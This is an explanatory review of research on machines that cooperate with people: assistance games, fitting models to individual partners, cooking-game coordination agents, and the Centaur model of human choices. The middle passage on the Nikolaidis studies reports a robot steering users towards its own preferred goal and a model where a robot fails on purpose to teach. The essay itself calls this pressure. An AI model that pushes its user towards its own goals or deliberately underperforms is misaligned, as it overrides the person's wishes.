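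But teaching depends on a shared understanding of the signals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best that two players could do if they agreed on their strategies in advance, which they acknowledge is clearly infeasible with real people. If Tom did nothing because his phone rang, the robot would take this as a signal and start making him a sandwich.

In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people played the game with two robots, one that expected to be taught and one that didn't, and were told which was which. The difference in success across all the games was not significant (p = 0.08), but the robot that expected teaching did significantly better when there were five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many reported behaving similarly with both robots, so people may teach by habit. But most participants had a technical background, and the games lasted only two rounds.

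### Partners who interpret the machine's actions

People also try to work out what the machine is doing. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) describe a person and a machine that need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The person is closer to the hydrant. A machine that expects the person to take the nearest tool will make a long trip to the extinguisher. But if the machine heads for the hydrant and the person notices, the person can get the extinguisher, and the team finishes sooner.

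Yu and colleagues studied this question in a grid game where each player can reach two goals, a star and a triangle, and the pair scores only if both players choose the same shape. They first trained a neural network on real players' moves. It predicted new players' moves correctly 79% of the time, compared with 45% for a model in which everyone takes the shortest path. They then built a model of a person who watches the other player's moves, uses Bayes' rule to guess that player's goal, and acts on the guess.

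A wrong assumption about how the partner responds lowered the machine's score in both directions. With simulated partners who took the machine's intentions into account, a machine trained to expect this scored 0.77, and the best of four other designs scored 0.66. With simulated partners who ignored its intentions, the same machine scored 0.58, compared with 0.63 for a machine trained for such partners.

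In the final experiment, 400 people each played 30 games with one of the five machines. The machine that took their beliefs into account did significantly better than the other four. But when machines didn't act in ways that made their goals clear, participants in a separate experiment guessed those goals correctly only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yu and colleagues used one model of beliefs for everyone, so the study supports modelling how people interpret a machine but doesn't show whether to fit that model to each person.

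### Partners who may adapt

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) treats individual differences as central. In its model, a person remembers the robot's last few moves, infers which plan it is following, and switches to that plan with some probability. This probability, the person's adaptability, differs from person to person, and the robot doesn't know it at the start.

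In one task, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The person prefers the bottle on the left, but the robot rates the one on the right higher, for instance because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. The robot first moves straight ahead, between the two, while monitoring the joystick. If the person starts steering right, the robot guides them to the bottle on the right. If they keep pushing left, it goes left to keep their trust.

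Suppose that half of all users are adaptable and follow the robot's lead 80% of the time, while the rest are stubborn and follow it 10% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) When a user keeps pushing left, the probability that they are stubborn rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%. Moving straight ahead tests whether the user is adaptable and delays the robot only slightly.

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this adaptive robot with one that always followed the user's preference and one that always went for the bottle it rated higher. Teams with the adaptive robot performed significantly better than teams with the obedient one because many users changed their minds. Users trusted these two robots about equally. The robot that ignored its users performed best but lost their trust.

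These results need careful interpretation because performance here means reaching the goal that the robot rated higher. The robot has its own reward function, so this is no longer an assistance game. Persuading the user may serve what they want if the robot knows that the right bottle is heavier and the user doesn't. But if the user simply likes the left bottle, the same behaviour is pressure, and it is still scored as a success. In a related model for clearing a table, the robot could even fail on purpose so that the person would learn from the failure.

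Some parameters don't have to be estimated from scratch for each partner. In another task, Nikolaidis and colleagues noticed that people followed only a few main strategies, though very many were possible. Their robot learned these strategies from recorded demonstrations, and then only had to work out which one a new partner was using.

### The limits of learning to cooperate

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that without assumptions about how partners respond, no learning method can reliably learn from experience what works with each one.

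Uncertainty about a partner is most clearly harmful when the partner is unforgiving. Suppose a learner and its partner score 2 points a day if they use the same filing system and 1 point if the partner gives up and works alone. One kind of partner uses system A until the learner tries B, then works alone forever. Another kind uses B until the learner tries A. The learner's first choice determines its score from then on, so the best it can do is toss a coin and average 1.5 points a day, when it could have scored 2 with either partner if it had known which kind it had.

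Learning to cooperate can be just as impossible even with forgiving partners, with whom the learner can always recover from its mistakes. With such a partner, sticking to any one option from now on gives the same long-run average score whatever happened before. Suppose there are N options, and the pair scores 1 when both choose the same option and 0 otherwise.

If the learner eventually settles on one option, the partner can choose at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner matches only one option, the one the learner was least likely to settle on. If instead the learner never stops experimenting, the partner can choose at random for longer than the learner usually stays with an option, and start matching it only after that. The learner almost never stays long enough to find out that patience would have paid. In both cases, it usually scores only about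 1/N on average when it could have scored 1. Some learners may do either, depending on chance, but they still lose at least about

½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

per round. With ten options, that is 0.32 points.

This partner is unrealistic, because it has to know the learner's entire method and use it to avoid cooperating. For some learning methods, the partner's strategy may be impossible for a computer to run. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a learner could cope with every partner that a computer can run.

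Some ordinary behaviour causes a milder form of the problem, though. A partner may respond to the average of everything the learner has done. If the learner has used system A for 1,000 days, it has to use B for about another 1,000 before such a partner follows. After a one-month trial, the learner would wrongly conclude that the partner will never change. Tom may respond similarly if an assistant improves after years of booking him bad connections.

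To avoid the impossibility result, a developer has to assume something about partners. One possible assumption is that some fixed trial period is always long enough to reveal how well an option works, whatever happened earlier. Existing learning methods then succeed, but the assumption rules out the partner who responds to the average. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to, given their beliefs about the learner and the effort a complicated strategy takes. They don't yet have a learning method with a guarantee under this assumption.

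Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) prove such a guarantee in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, under two assumptions about the population that partners come from. The first is that people do nearly as well, whoever they interact with, as they would have by always taking the single action that turned out best. The second is that they can reach efficient arrangements with one another. A machine can then study records of people working together and imitate a typical person just long enough to learn what its partner prefers. After that, it commits to a fixed strategy that suits the partner and lets the partner adjust.

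The guarantee depends on people both avoiding regret and cooperating well with each other. People who only avoid regret might settle into wasteful habits and have no reason to reveal their preferences. If they only cooperate well with each other, they might respond to an outsider's mistake by refusing to cooperate again. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee requires a lot of data. With three possible actions, each extra round of imitation multiplies the number of records needed by more than nine. Çelikok and colleagues haven't tested the strategy on people.

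A general model of a person can supply assumptions of this kind too, because it limits the ways in which any partner might respond.

### Planning around a partner's habits

Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents*, tested how much a machine gains by planning for its partner's quirks. A person and a machine look for the highest point of an unknown function of two variables. In each round, the machine picks one variable, the person sees it and picks the other, and both learn the result. The task resembles searching for the best cake recipe in 20 attempts, with the machine setting the oven temperature and the person then choosing the baking time.

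The simulated people differ in two parameters. Conservatism, α, sets how much they cling to what they already believe:

new belief = α × old belief + (1 − α) × belief after a correct Bayesian update

Explorativeness, β, sets how strongly they are drawn to values they know little about. They tend to pick the value with the highest

expected result + β × uncertainty

The machine knows neither parameter at the start. It estimates both from the person's choices and simulates how the person would respond to each of its possible moves. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure the best point found:

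| Design | Score after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| One agent controls both variables | 88.9 |
| Machine plans for its partner | 73.5 to 79.3 |
| Machine picks what looks best and ignores its partner | 67.5 to 71.0 |
| Machine picks at random | 58.7 to 71.0 |
| Both variables random | 52.3 |

The ranges cover four kinds of simulated person. Planning for the partner helped with all four, though standard deviations between runs were above 20 points. It is unclear whether conservative people benefited more, because the paper's equation and its description of the experiment define α in opposite ways.

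The gain may not have come from estimating each person's parameters and knowledge. When Khoshvishkaie and colleagues gave the machine the person's true parameters and prior knowledge, its average score was still about 76. They didn't test a machine that planned for an average partner, which might have done just as well.

The machine also hedged against errors in its model by giving some weight to points that looked promising on its own information. Without this hedge, it did slightly better with partners who explored little but worse with those who explored a lot. With one kind of explorer it scored 66.6, slightly below the 67.5 of the machine that ignored its partner. All the partners were simulated, and the machine took about a minute to compute each move, which is too slow for most real work.

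### Larger assistance games

Computing time limits assistance games more generally. Malik and colleagues' exact method handled six recipes in 0.3 seconds, and their approximate methods handled up to seven ingredients. Real requests involve far more possibilities. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible settings of the reward parameters, the same as the number of ways to choose one of ten materials for each of 400 blocks in a building.

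No machine can store a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, or solve the game by checking them one at a time. *AssistanceZero* therefore builds on methods for solving very large games and for modelling human behaviour. But those 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities cover only what a person might want. A model of Tom would also have to include what he remembers, what he believes about the airport and how he responds to advice, and each of these multiplies the number of possibilities.

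## Do individual models help in tasks with real people?

Fitting a model to Tom is worth the computation only if the machine then helps him more than it would with a model of the average person. Experiments with real people could test this, but most make a different comparison. Some compare a machine that has a model of people with one that has none. Others compare an average human model with a range of artificial training partners. Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking robot, for instance, used one risk-aware model for everybody. Such results can show that preparing a machine for people in general helps, but not whether knowing which person it is working with helps.

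### Cooking with an average human

Much of this research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The cooks can block each other, and in one kitchen neither can finish a soup alone.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then trained an agent, by trial and reward, to cook with this network. They compared it with two agents trained without any data from human play. One practised with copies of itself (self-play), and the other practised in a small group of agents that learned together.

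In simulation, the rivals scored very well with partners like themselves but far worse with a second imitation of people, built from separate recordings. The agent trained with the first imitation did much better than the rivals when paired with the second. An agent trained with the second imitation, which gave it an exact model of its partner, generally did better still. So a more accurate model could improve scores further, at least with a simulated partner.

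Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent that had trained with the human model scored significantly higher than both rivals. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better rival in the other two. Based on the reported statistics, the kind of agent accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores left after allowing for the kitchen and the player's position. Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games, many because people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

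In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks who walk in opposite directions collide. The agents trained without a human model kept to one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice of route when it carried onions. It had no prior information about that person, because the human model imitated many people at once. The test therefore compared a model of an average partner with no model, and the agent trained with the average-partner model did better.

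Imitations of people are erratic, so Carroll and colleagues also considered whether their agent had benefited only from encountering a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that enough variety in training might recover most of the lost performance without human data.

### Cooking with many artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) supplied that variety in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved a copy of each one untrained, half trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 copies. Separate training gave these partners different habits, such as which way they walked round the ring, and the early versions were as clumsy as beginners.

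In the online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. The new agent made significantly more deliveries than one trained with an imitation of human players (t = 7.8). By a standard conversion, that difference explains about 3% of the remaining variation in deliveries, so it is reliable but not large. People also preferred the new agent, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.047).

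The less skilled training partners turned out to be essential. The table shows average deliveries per game with three kinds of artificial partner:

| Agent's training partners | Imitation of people | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| All three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |

With real people, adding the less skilled versions explained about 21% of the remaining variation, far more than switching from a human model to artificial partners did. People differ in skill, and an agent that has trained only with experts is unprepared for a beginner. Expanding the population beyond 32 agents hardly helped.

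The human model in this study was not a strong competitor. Strouse and colleagues trained it on half of the data from five recorded games per kitchen, and it was again one model for all players. Their result suggests that a wide range of artificial partners can prepare a machine better than a single model of the average human. It doesn't show how either would compare with a model of the individual.

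### The case for doing without an explicit model

An agent trained with many partners can still adapt to each one. Suppose that half of all people walk clockwise round the ring and half anticlockwise, and that a pair walks ten laps and earns a point for each lap they walk in the same direction. A machine that always walks clockwise averages 5 points, while one that picks a random direction for the first lap and then copies its partner averages 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. If the machine can remember the first lap, training it only to score well will favour copying, without a programmer having to define a parameter for direction.

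In general, this kind of training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average, over all training partners p, of the score S(π, p)

The best policy with a memory responds to each partner as if it had applied Bayes' rule, with the mix of training partners as the prior. It therefore gets the benefit of inference without an explicit θ or slow calculations while the partner waits. It also avoids the expense and loss of privacy of collecting human data.

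An agent that has practised with 96 partners may also avoid modelling errors, because it depends less on one description of its partner being right. Carroll and colleagues built a planner that chose its moves using an explicit model of its partner. It did well with the exact model, but with a model based on other people's games, it often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing.

Later studies have strengthened this case. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, an agent that learned from partners with deliberately different conventions. The study tested four agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, these people averaged a score of 3.25 with an expert human partner and scored higher only with CoMeDi (p = 0.045). *CooT* (2025) presents an agent that adapts to a partner by reading the record of their games together, without a separate model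 of the person.

The most recent evidence comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained an agent with varied kitchens as well as varied partners. In their study, 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that it had never seen. It scored significantly higher than each of the others, which included CoMeDi and an agent that used Strouse and colleagues' method, even though most of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

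PACE, one of the defeated agents, received an extra reward in training for identifying its partner. The two agents differ in too many other ways to tell whether its defeat counts against explicit identification.

Zhang and colleagues' agent also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does. Its training objective was

J(π) − λ · (prediction error)

where λ sets how much prediction matters. Without the prediction task, it did worse with unfamiliar artificial partners. With it, the researchers could read from the agent's internal state how skilled its partner was. So the agent had learned something very like a capacity parameter, although nobody had told it that people have capacities. The two positions are closer than they first appear, since both can end up with a description of the individual. They differ over whether a theory or the training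 should determine what the description contains.

### What the training partners leave out

A machine can learn to recognise only the kinds of variation it encounters in training. The training partners in Strouse and colleagues' work had different habits and skills, but they all wanted to deliver as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of a partner with a different preference. The kitchen offers onions and tomatoes, but the person dislikes onions and takes only tomatoes. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, and the resulting mixed soups were worth nothing.

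More varied training partners can fix a particular gap. The remedy in that paper was to add partners with unusual preferences, even ones that earn fewer points. *PopGen* (2026) generates partners that play recognisably different roles, though it reports this result only for simulated partners. With a partner that filled the pots and started the cooking but never served, an agent trained on the generated partners served about eight soups per game and added almost no onions. With a partner that fetched dishes and served but never handled onions, it added about five onions and served nothing. The agent that used Strouse and colleagues' method kept trying to dish up soup with both partners, and did little when its partner had already taken that job.

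But the machine can train with partners who hate onions only if somebody thinks to include them. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) point out that it is hard to choose a population varied enough to cover real people but not so varied that cooperation becomes impossible. They also object that a machine trained this way has no explicit model that anyone can consult.

Overcooked is also unusually favourable to this approach. A computer can simulate millions of games, the score is known, and a partner's habits show within seconds. Strouse and colleagues say that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and that their agents are not designed to infer human preferences in general. A travel assistant has no simulator of Tom's life, and it also has to learn what he considers a good trip.

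### Working out the partner during the game

Explicit models can also adapt during play. Laidlaw and Dragan began with a weakness of the noisy-rational model. Once a person's preferences are known, the model treats each action as an independent random choice, so it can't use their past actions to predict what they will do next in the same situation. If someone takes a slightly longer route to work every day, the model will keep underestimating the chance that they take it again.

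Their alternative gives a probability to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. Suppose 30% of people habitually take route A and 70% the shorter route B, and everyone departs from their habit one day in ten. Before observing anyone, the chance that a person takes A is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. After seeing that person take A on four days, a noisy-rational model with the same starting point would still predict 34%, while a model of habits would predict 90%.

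In Overcooked, Laidlaw and Dragan represented each possible policy by 1,000 numbers and trained a network to turn those numbers into actions. The training required only the game's rules and score, with no human data. When they tested the model on recordings of real people, it predicted players' actions within one game of about three minutes nearly as well as an imitation model trained on many other games. The noisy-rational model did no better than random guessing. Part of that gap came from how often people stood still. When the researchers ignored those moments, the noisy-rational model improved but still predicted less accurately than their model.

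Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cook with the policies in this model. Only some of these agents could remember what their partner had done, so comparing them with the rest is close to comparing an individual model with an average one. The two kinds performed about equally well. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the agents with memory may have been harder to train. Memory may also have helped little because the partner was a simulation that imitated many players pooled together, so it probably had few individual habits worth remembering.

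*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines explicit inference about the partner with training on a varied population. Its agent, TALENTS, learns to compress games between artificial players into short descriptions, which a clustering method sorts into types. It then practises with partners of each type and is told which type it has. With a new partner, it compares the partner's actions with those predicted for each type and plays as if the partner were the type that fits best.

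The agent also allows for people who change roles halfway through. After every update, it redistributes a small share of the probability across all the types. As an invented example, suppose there are two types, and each action is four times as likely under the type the partner is following. If the partner switches types after 20 actions, ordinary Bayesian updating needs 21 actions of the new type before that type becomes the more probable one. With 2% of the probability redistributed after each update, it takes three.

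The paper reports that TALENTS outperformed existing agents when playing with people, in a harder version of the game with two recipes and time limits on orders. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adds that people preferred TALENTS for its fluency and trustworthiness. Of the cooking studies, this one comes closest to supporting the proposal. But TALENTS sorts people into types found among artificial players, and it doesn't separate what people want from what they can do. The agents it beat were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much inferring a person's type contributed.

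### A predicted advantage that failed with people

In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez used a model from psychology with interpretable parameters. In their task, a medic and a firefighter try to rescue as many people as possible from a burning building. Each chooses one of two rooms without talking to the other. Sometimes they should choose the same room, so that the firefighter can control the fire while the medic works. If each room holds few victims, they should split up.

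The model of the human player assumes that people choose the room that led to the best results in similar past situations, with more weight on recent ones. One parameter sets how fast memories fade. With the default settings and no noise, an experience from ten trials ago has about 4% of the weight of an equally relevant one from the last trial. For someone whose memories fade at half the rate, it has about 20%, so two people with these different rates can choose different rooms after seeing the same results.

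Seow and colleagues built two machine partners on this theory. The simpler one learned which rooms gave rewards and ignored the other player. The second predicted which room its partner would choose, using the model with default parameters, then picked the best room given that prediction. In simulations, pairs with one machine of each kind did best, especially on trials where they had to split up. People should therefore have done better with the machine that predicted its partner's choice.

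They didn't. The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the results of 194. They scaled each trial's score from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best:

| Machine partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always makes the best choice | 0.86 |
| Ignores its partner | 0.65 |
| Predicts its partner | 0.64 |
| Chooses at random | 0.54 |

The estimated effect of prediction was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.008. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treated all 17,460 trials as independent observations, although each person supplied 90 of them. The result therefore probably rules out a gain of 0.01 less firmly than it seems to.

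Seow and colleagues favour the explanation that the machine predicted people badly. With default parameters, the model matched at most 65% of participants' choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. Fitting five parameters to each participant raised the match to 80%. When the researchers replayed the participants' recorded choices with a machine that used the fitted parameters, the machine's advantage partly returned, but only on trials where the players had to split up.

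Three problems limit what this result shows about individual models. The researchers fitted each person's parameters to the same choices they then used to test the predictions, so the machine had information about how the person would play that it would not have had in advance. The recorded choices also could not change in response to the machine's new behaviour. Finally, the researchers compared the individual parameters with default ones, not with the best single set for all 194 people, which might have provided much of the improvement. The study therefore shows that a poor model of the partner can wipe out a theoretical advantage, but not that fixing this requires a separate model for each person.

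### Predicting individual chess players and drivers

Chess researchers have made the right comparison, between individual and population models, but only for prediction. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), by McIlroy-Young and colleagues, starts with Maia, a neural network that predicts human players' moves, and trains it further on one person's games. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), these individual models predict their player's moves more accurately than population models do. The population models had learned from far more games, so the advantage must come from something particular to the player.

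The difficulty was that these models needed about 5,000 games per player, and fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, a popular chess site, have played that many. At ten minutes a game, that is 35 days of non-stop play. The method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* needs only 20 games, or a little over three hours. It starts with a description of players with similar ability or style, then adjusts it to the new player, much as partial pooling does.

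These models imitate a player's moves without explaining them, so a coach couldn't use the models to find out why a player blundered. The players also had no partner, so there was no cooperation for better prediction to improve.

Research on driving has used a parameter with a clearer meaning. In *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Schwarting and colleagues describe each driver by an angle φ, which sets how much they care about others:

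utility = cos φ × own benefit + sin φ × other driver's benefit

A selfish driver has an angle φ of 0°, and one who weighs their own and others' interests equally has 45°. If letting a car merge delays the driver by two seconds and saves the other car five, the driver will give way if φ is above about 22°. The method estimates φ from how a driver moves, and taking it into account reduced errors in predicting human drivers' paths by 25%. This result is again for prediction on recorded traffic, where nobody could react to the machine. Using one moderate φ for all drivers might have achieved part of the reduction, since the average driver is not completely selfish.

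### What would decide between the two positions

A fair test would give the same people several machine partners that differ as little as possible except in what they know about the person:

| Machine | What it knows about its partner |
|---|---|
| Average | Parameters fitted to the population, never changed |
| Fitted | The same model, with parameters updated for this partner |
| Swapped | The same model, with another participant's parameters |
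| Implicit | No explicit parameters, but a memory and training with varied partners |

If the fitted machine did no better than the average one, the proposal would have failed in that task, even if the fitted machine predicted people well. The swapped machine would show whether any gain came from the person's own parameters, as Higashi's similar test did for prediction. Comparing the fitted and implicit machines would show whether an explicit model works better than varied training.

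A test of individual models would need partners who differ in ways that change how the machine should help them. In ordinary Overcooked, everyone wants the same soup. Researchers could privately pay some participants more for tomato soup, hide part of the kitchen from others, and give a third group outdated recipe instructions. The groups would then differ in utility, capacities and experience, and the machine would have to respond differently to each. If the implicit machine's training included all these kinds of people, it would probably do at least as well as the fitted one.

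The test should therefore also include a change the machine never met with its training partners, such as a new recipe halfway through. This is where an explicit model should have its best chance of outperforming an implicit one, because a person who forgets instructions will forget the new ones too. If the implicit machine performed just as well, there would be little reason to build explicit models for cooperation, though developers might still want them to understand what the machine has inferred about someone.

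A machine that misunderstands its partner may still get a good score because the partner can adapt to it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes a study in which people who cooked with an artificial partner took on more and more of the deliveries while the team's score stayed flat. Carroll and colleagues likewise suspected that self-play agents looked better than they were because people had learned to work around them. Researchers should therefore measure how much the person had to adapt, as well as the score.

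The test would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two machines, if the same people tried both and the average difference was a fifth of its standard deviation. The cooking studies had between 25 and 114 participants. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), one of the latest, had 30 and compared three agents that were trained differently.

Nobody seems to have run such a test with people. Building the fitted machine is harder than paying for participants, because it needs a general model of a cook whose parameters cover what the person wants, can do and believes. The models in the cooking studies describe habits, skill levels or roles, and none of them separates wants, abilities and beliefs. Money can't be the main reason, because at the average of $10.74 that Strouse and colleagues paid each participant, 200 people would cost about $2,150.

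## Can a language model be fitted to one person?

A large language model may have learned from text a general model of how a person cooks, drives and books flights, which nobody has written down as equations. People have written at length about what they want, what they forgot and why they missed the train. If a language model could read a page about Tom and then predict what he would do, psychologists wouldn't need a separate theory for each part of his life. Developers can fit such a model to Tom by describing him in the prompt or by adjusting some of the numbers inside the model.

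### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to turn a language model into a general model of people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built it from the records of 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, starting with the instructions, followed by everything the participant saw, chose and received. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. The training left the original model unchanged and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the total.

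They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score was the average of

−log p(choice | instructions, the participant's earlier trials)

so a lower score means that the model gave a higher probability to what people really did. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of existing cognitive models, including one based on prospect theory, 0.56. In other words, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. It beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

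Centaur could also predict people's choices after some changes to the tasks. When a game's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 60%, compared with 54% for a cognitive model. In a game with three options instead of two, the figures were 66% and 38%. Random guessing would give 33%, so the cognitive model, whose parameters came from the two-option game, hardly transferred.

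### Predicting a person or a population

Centaur had an advantage in these comparisons because it could adapt to each participant, reading everything they had done so far in the session before each prediction. The cognitive models could learn from rewards during a task, but Binz and colleagues gave each one a single set of parameters for all participants, so Centaur was competing with average-partner models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers typically fit them to each participant.

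Fitting them to each participant might have closed some of the gap. Centaur's lead could come from a better account of people in general, from adapting to each participant, or from both. Researchers could test this with a swap like Higashi's, giving Centaur another participant's earlier choices, on tasks where people choose between unrelated gambles and earlier trials give no information about which option is better.

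Binz and colleagues report that Centaur captures differences between people as well as average behavior. They had it play a game by itself, with its own choices added to the text. In some runs it planned ahead, in others it repeated choices that had been rewarded, and in others it mixed the two. Human players varied in the same way.

However, a model can reproduce a population without reliably predicting anyone in it. Suppose half of all travellers are cautious and half are bold. A simulator that tosses a coin to decide which kind to imitate will match the population on average, but it will be wrong about any given traveller half the time.

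*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in a way that requires it to model only the population. Centaur simulated 25 participants in each of fifty experiments, and the researchers tested theories based on the simulated choices in ten experiments with people. The paper concludes that such theories can generalise to humans. But the 25 participants were all the same model, answering the same questions in the same order. They differed only in the labels on the options and the randomness of their choices, so none represented a particular real person.

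Binz and colleagues list individual differences among the gaps in their data. They would like to add each participant's age, personality and social background to the text so that a later model could learn how these affect choices.

### From one choice to a whole trip

Predicting Tom's next choice is easier than predicting a whole trip, where each choice depends on the ones before it. Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice. Suppose someone plays one of two slot machines 50 times, notices that the other has become better, and plays that one 50 times. The rule gets 98 of the 99 predictions right, but if it played by itself, it would never change machines.

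They found signs of this problem in Centaur. In one task, the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less, and in some runs it never switched. The participants in that task were simulated with a standard learning formula, so the result is weaker than it sounds. It shows that Centaur differs from the formula, which may not describe people perfectly either.

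Their other two tests used data from people. In the first task, people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur didn't show this difference when it played the task itself, although Binz and colleagues had found that its average winnings and exploration in the same task resembled people's. Whether it behaves like a human may therefore depend on which feature of behaviour one compares. In the second task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on this task, made far more errors than people did and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model did.

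*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable, and says that data from models like Centaur are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. But it recommends that researchers keep checking simulators against new human data, which is much what the critics propose.

### Does Centaur use shortcuts?

A second line of criticism is that Centaur may predict choices without understanding the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised this possibility, and Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They changed the text in three ways:

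| What Centaur saw | Result compared with cognitive models |
|---|---|
| No instructions, but a full record of the trials | Better on all four tasks |
| A false instruction always to answer J, and a full record of the trials | Better on all four tasks |
| Only the participant's string of choices | Better on two of the four tasks |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text, so the instructions had some effect on its predictions.

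The false instruction is not a very fair test, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, not to follow instructions. If the record shows a participant pressing other keys, a good predictor should infer that this participant isn't following the instruction.

The result with only the choices is more worrying, but it also has a less damaging interpretation. People differ in how much they tend to repeat answers, so a model that captures this tendency has learned something about the individual. But such knowledge, like any record of habits, is little help to an assistant once circumstances change.

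### Getting an explanation out of the model

Even a perfect version of Centaur wouldn't show whether Tom refused a tight connection out of dread, bad information or a sore knee. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. The paper adds that the same method would probably fit any data with some regularity, whether or not a mind produced them.

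For a machine partner, this matters less if the language model can help researchers to find a readable model. Binz and colleagues give an example. Participants chose between two options that four experts had rated as good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. A second language model proposed that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule predicted badly. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert even though the other option had more good ratings. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture:

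score = σ × (ratings weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

Suppose only the best expert likes option A, while the second and third experts like option B. A scores 1 for everyone. B scores 0.75σ + 2(1 − σ), or 2 − 1.25σ, so people with σ above 0.8 tend to choose A and others tend to choose B. The researchers estimated σ separately for each participant, along with a noise parameter. The new model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

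This is the design with individual parameters again, except that a language model helped write the equation. An assistant could use σ directly, showing Tom what the best reviewer thinks of a hotel if his σ is high and the number of good reviews if it is low. However, the study covered one small task with fewer than 100 participants, and nobody has yet built a general model of a person this way.

### People simulated from what they have said

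Other researchers describe the individual in words. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer surveys as each of them. On questions from the General Social Survey, the model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time two weeks later, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a demographic description were about 71% as accurate.

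The comparison with people's own consistency is sensible, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the person would change two weeks later. But agreement can be high without much knowledge of the individual. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone agrees with 70% of them without using any information about who they are.

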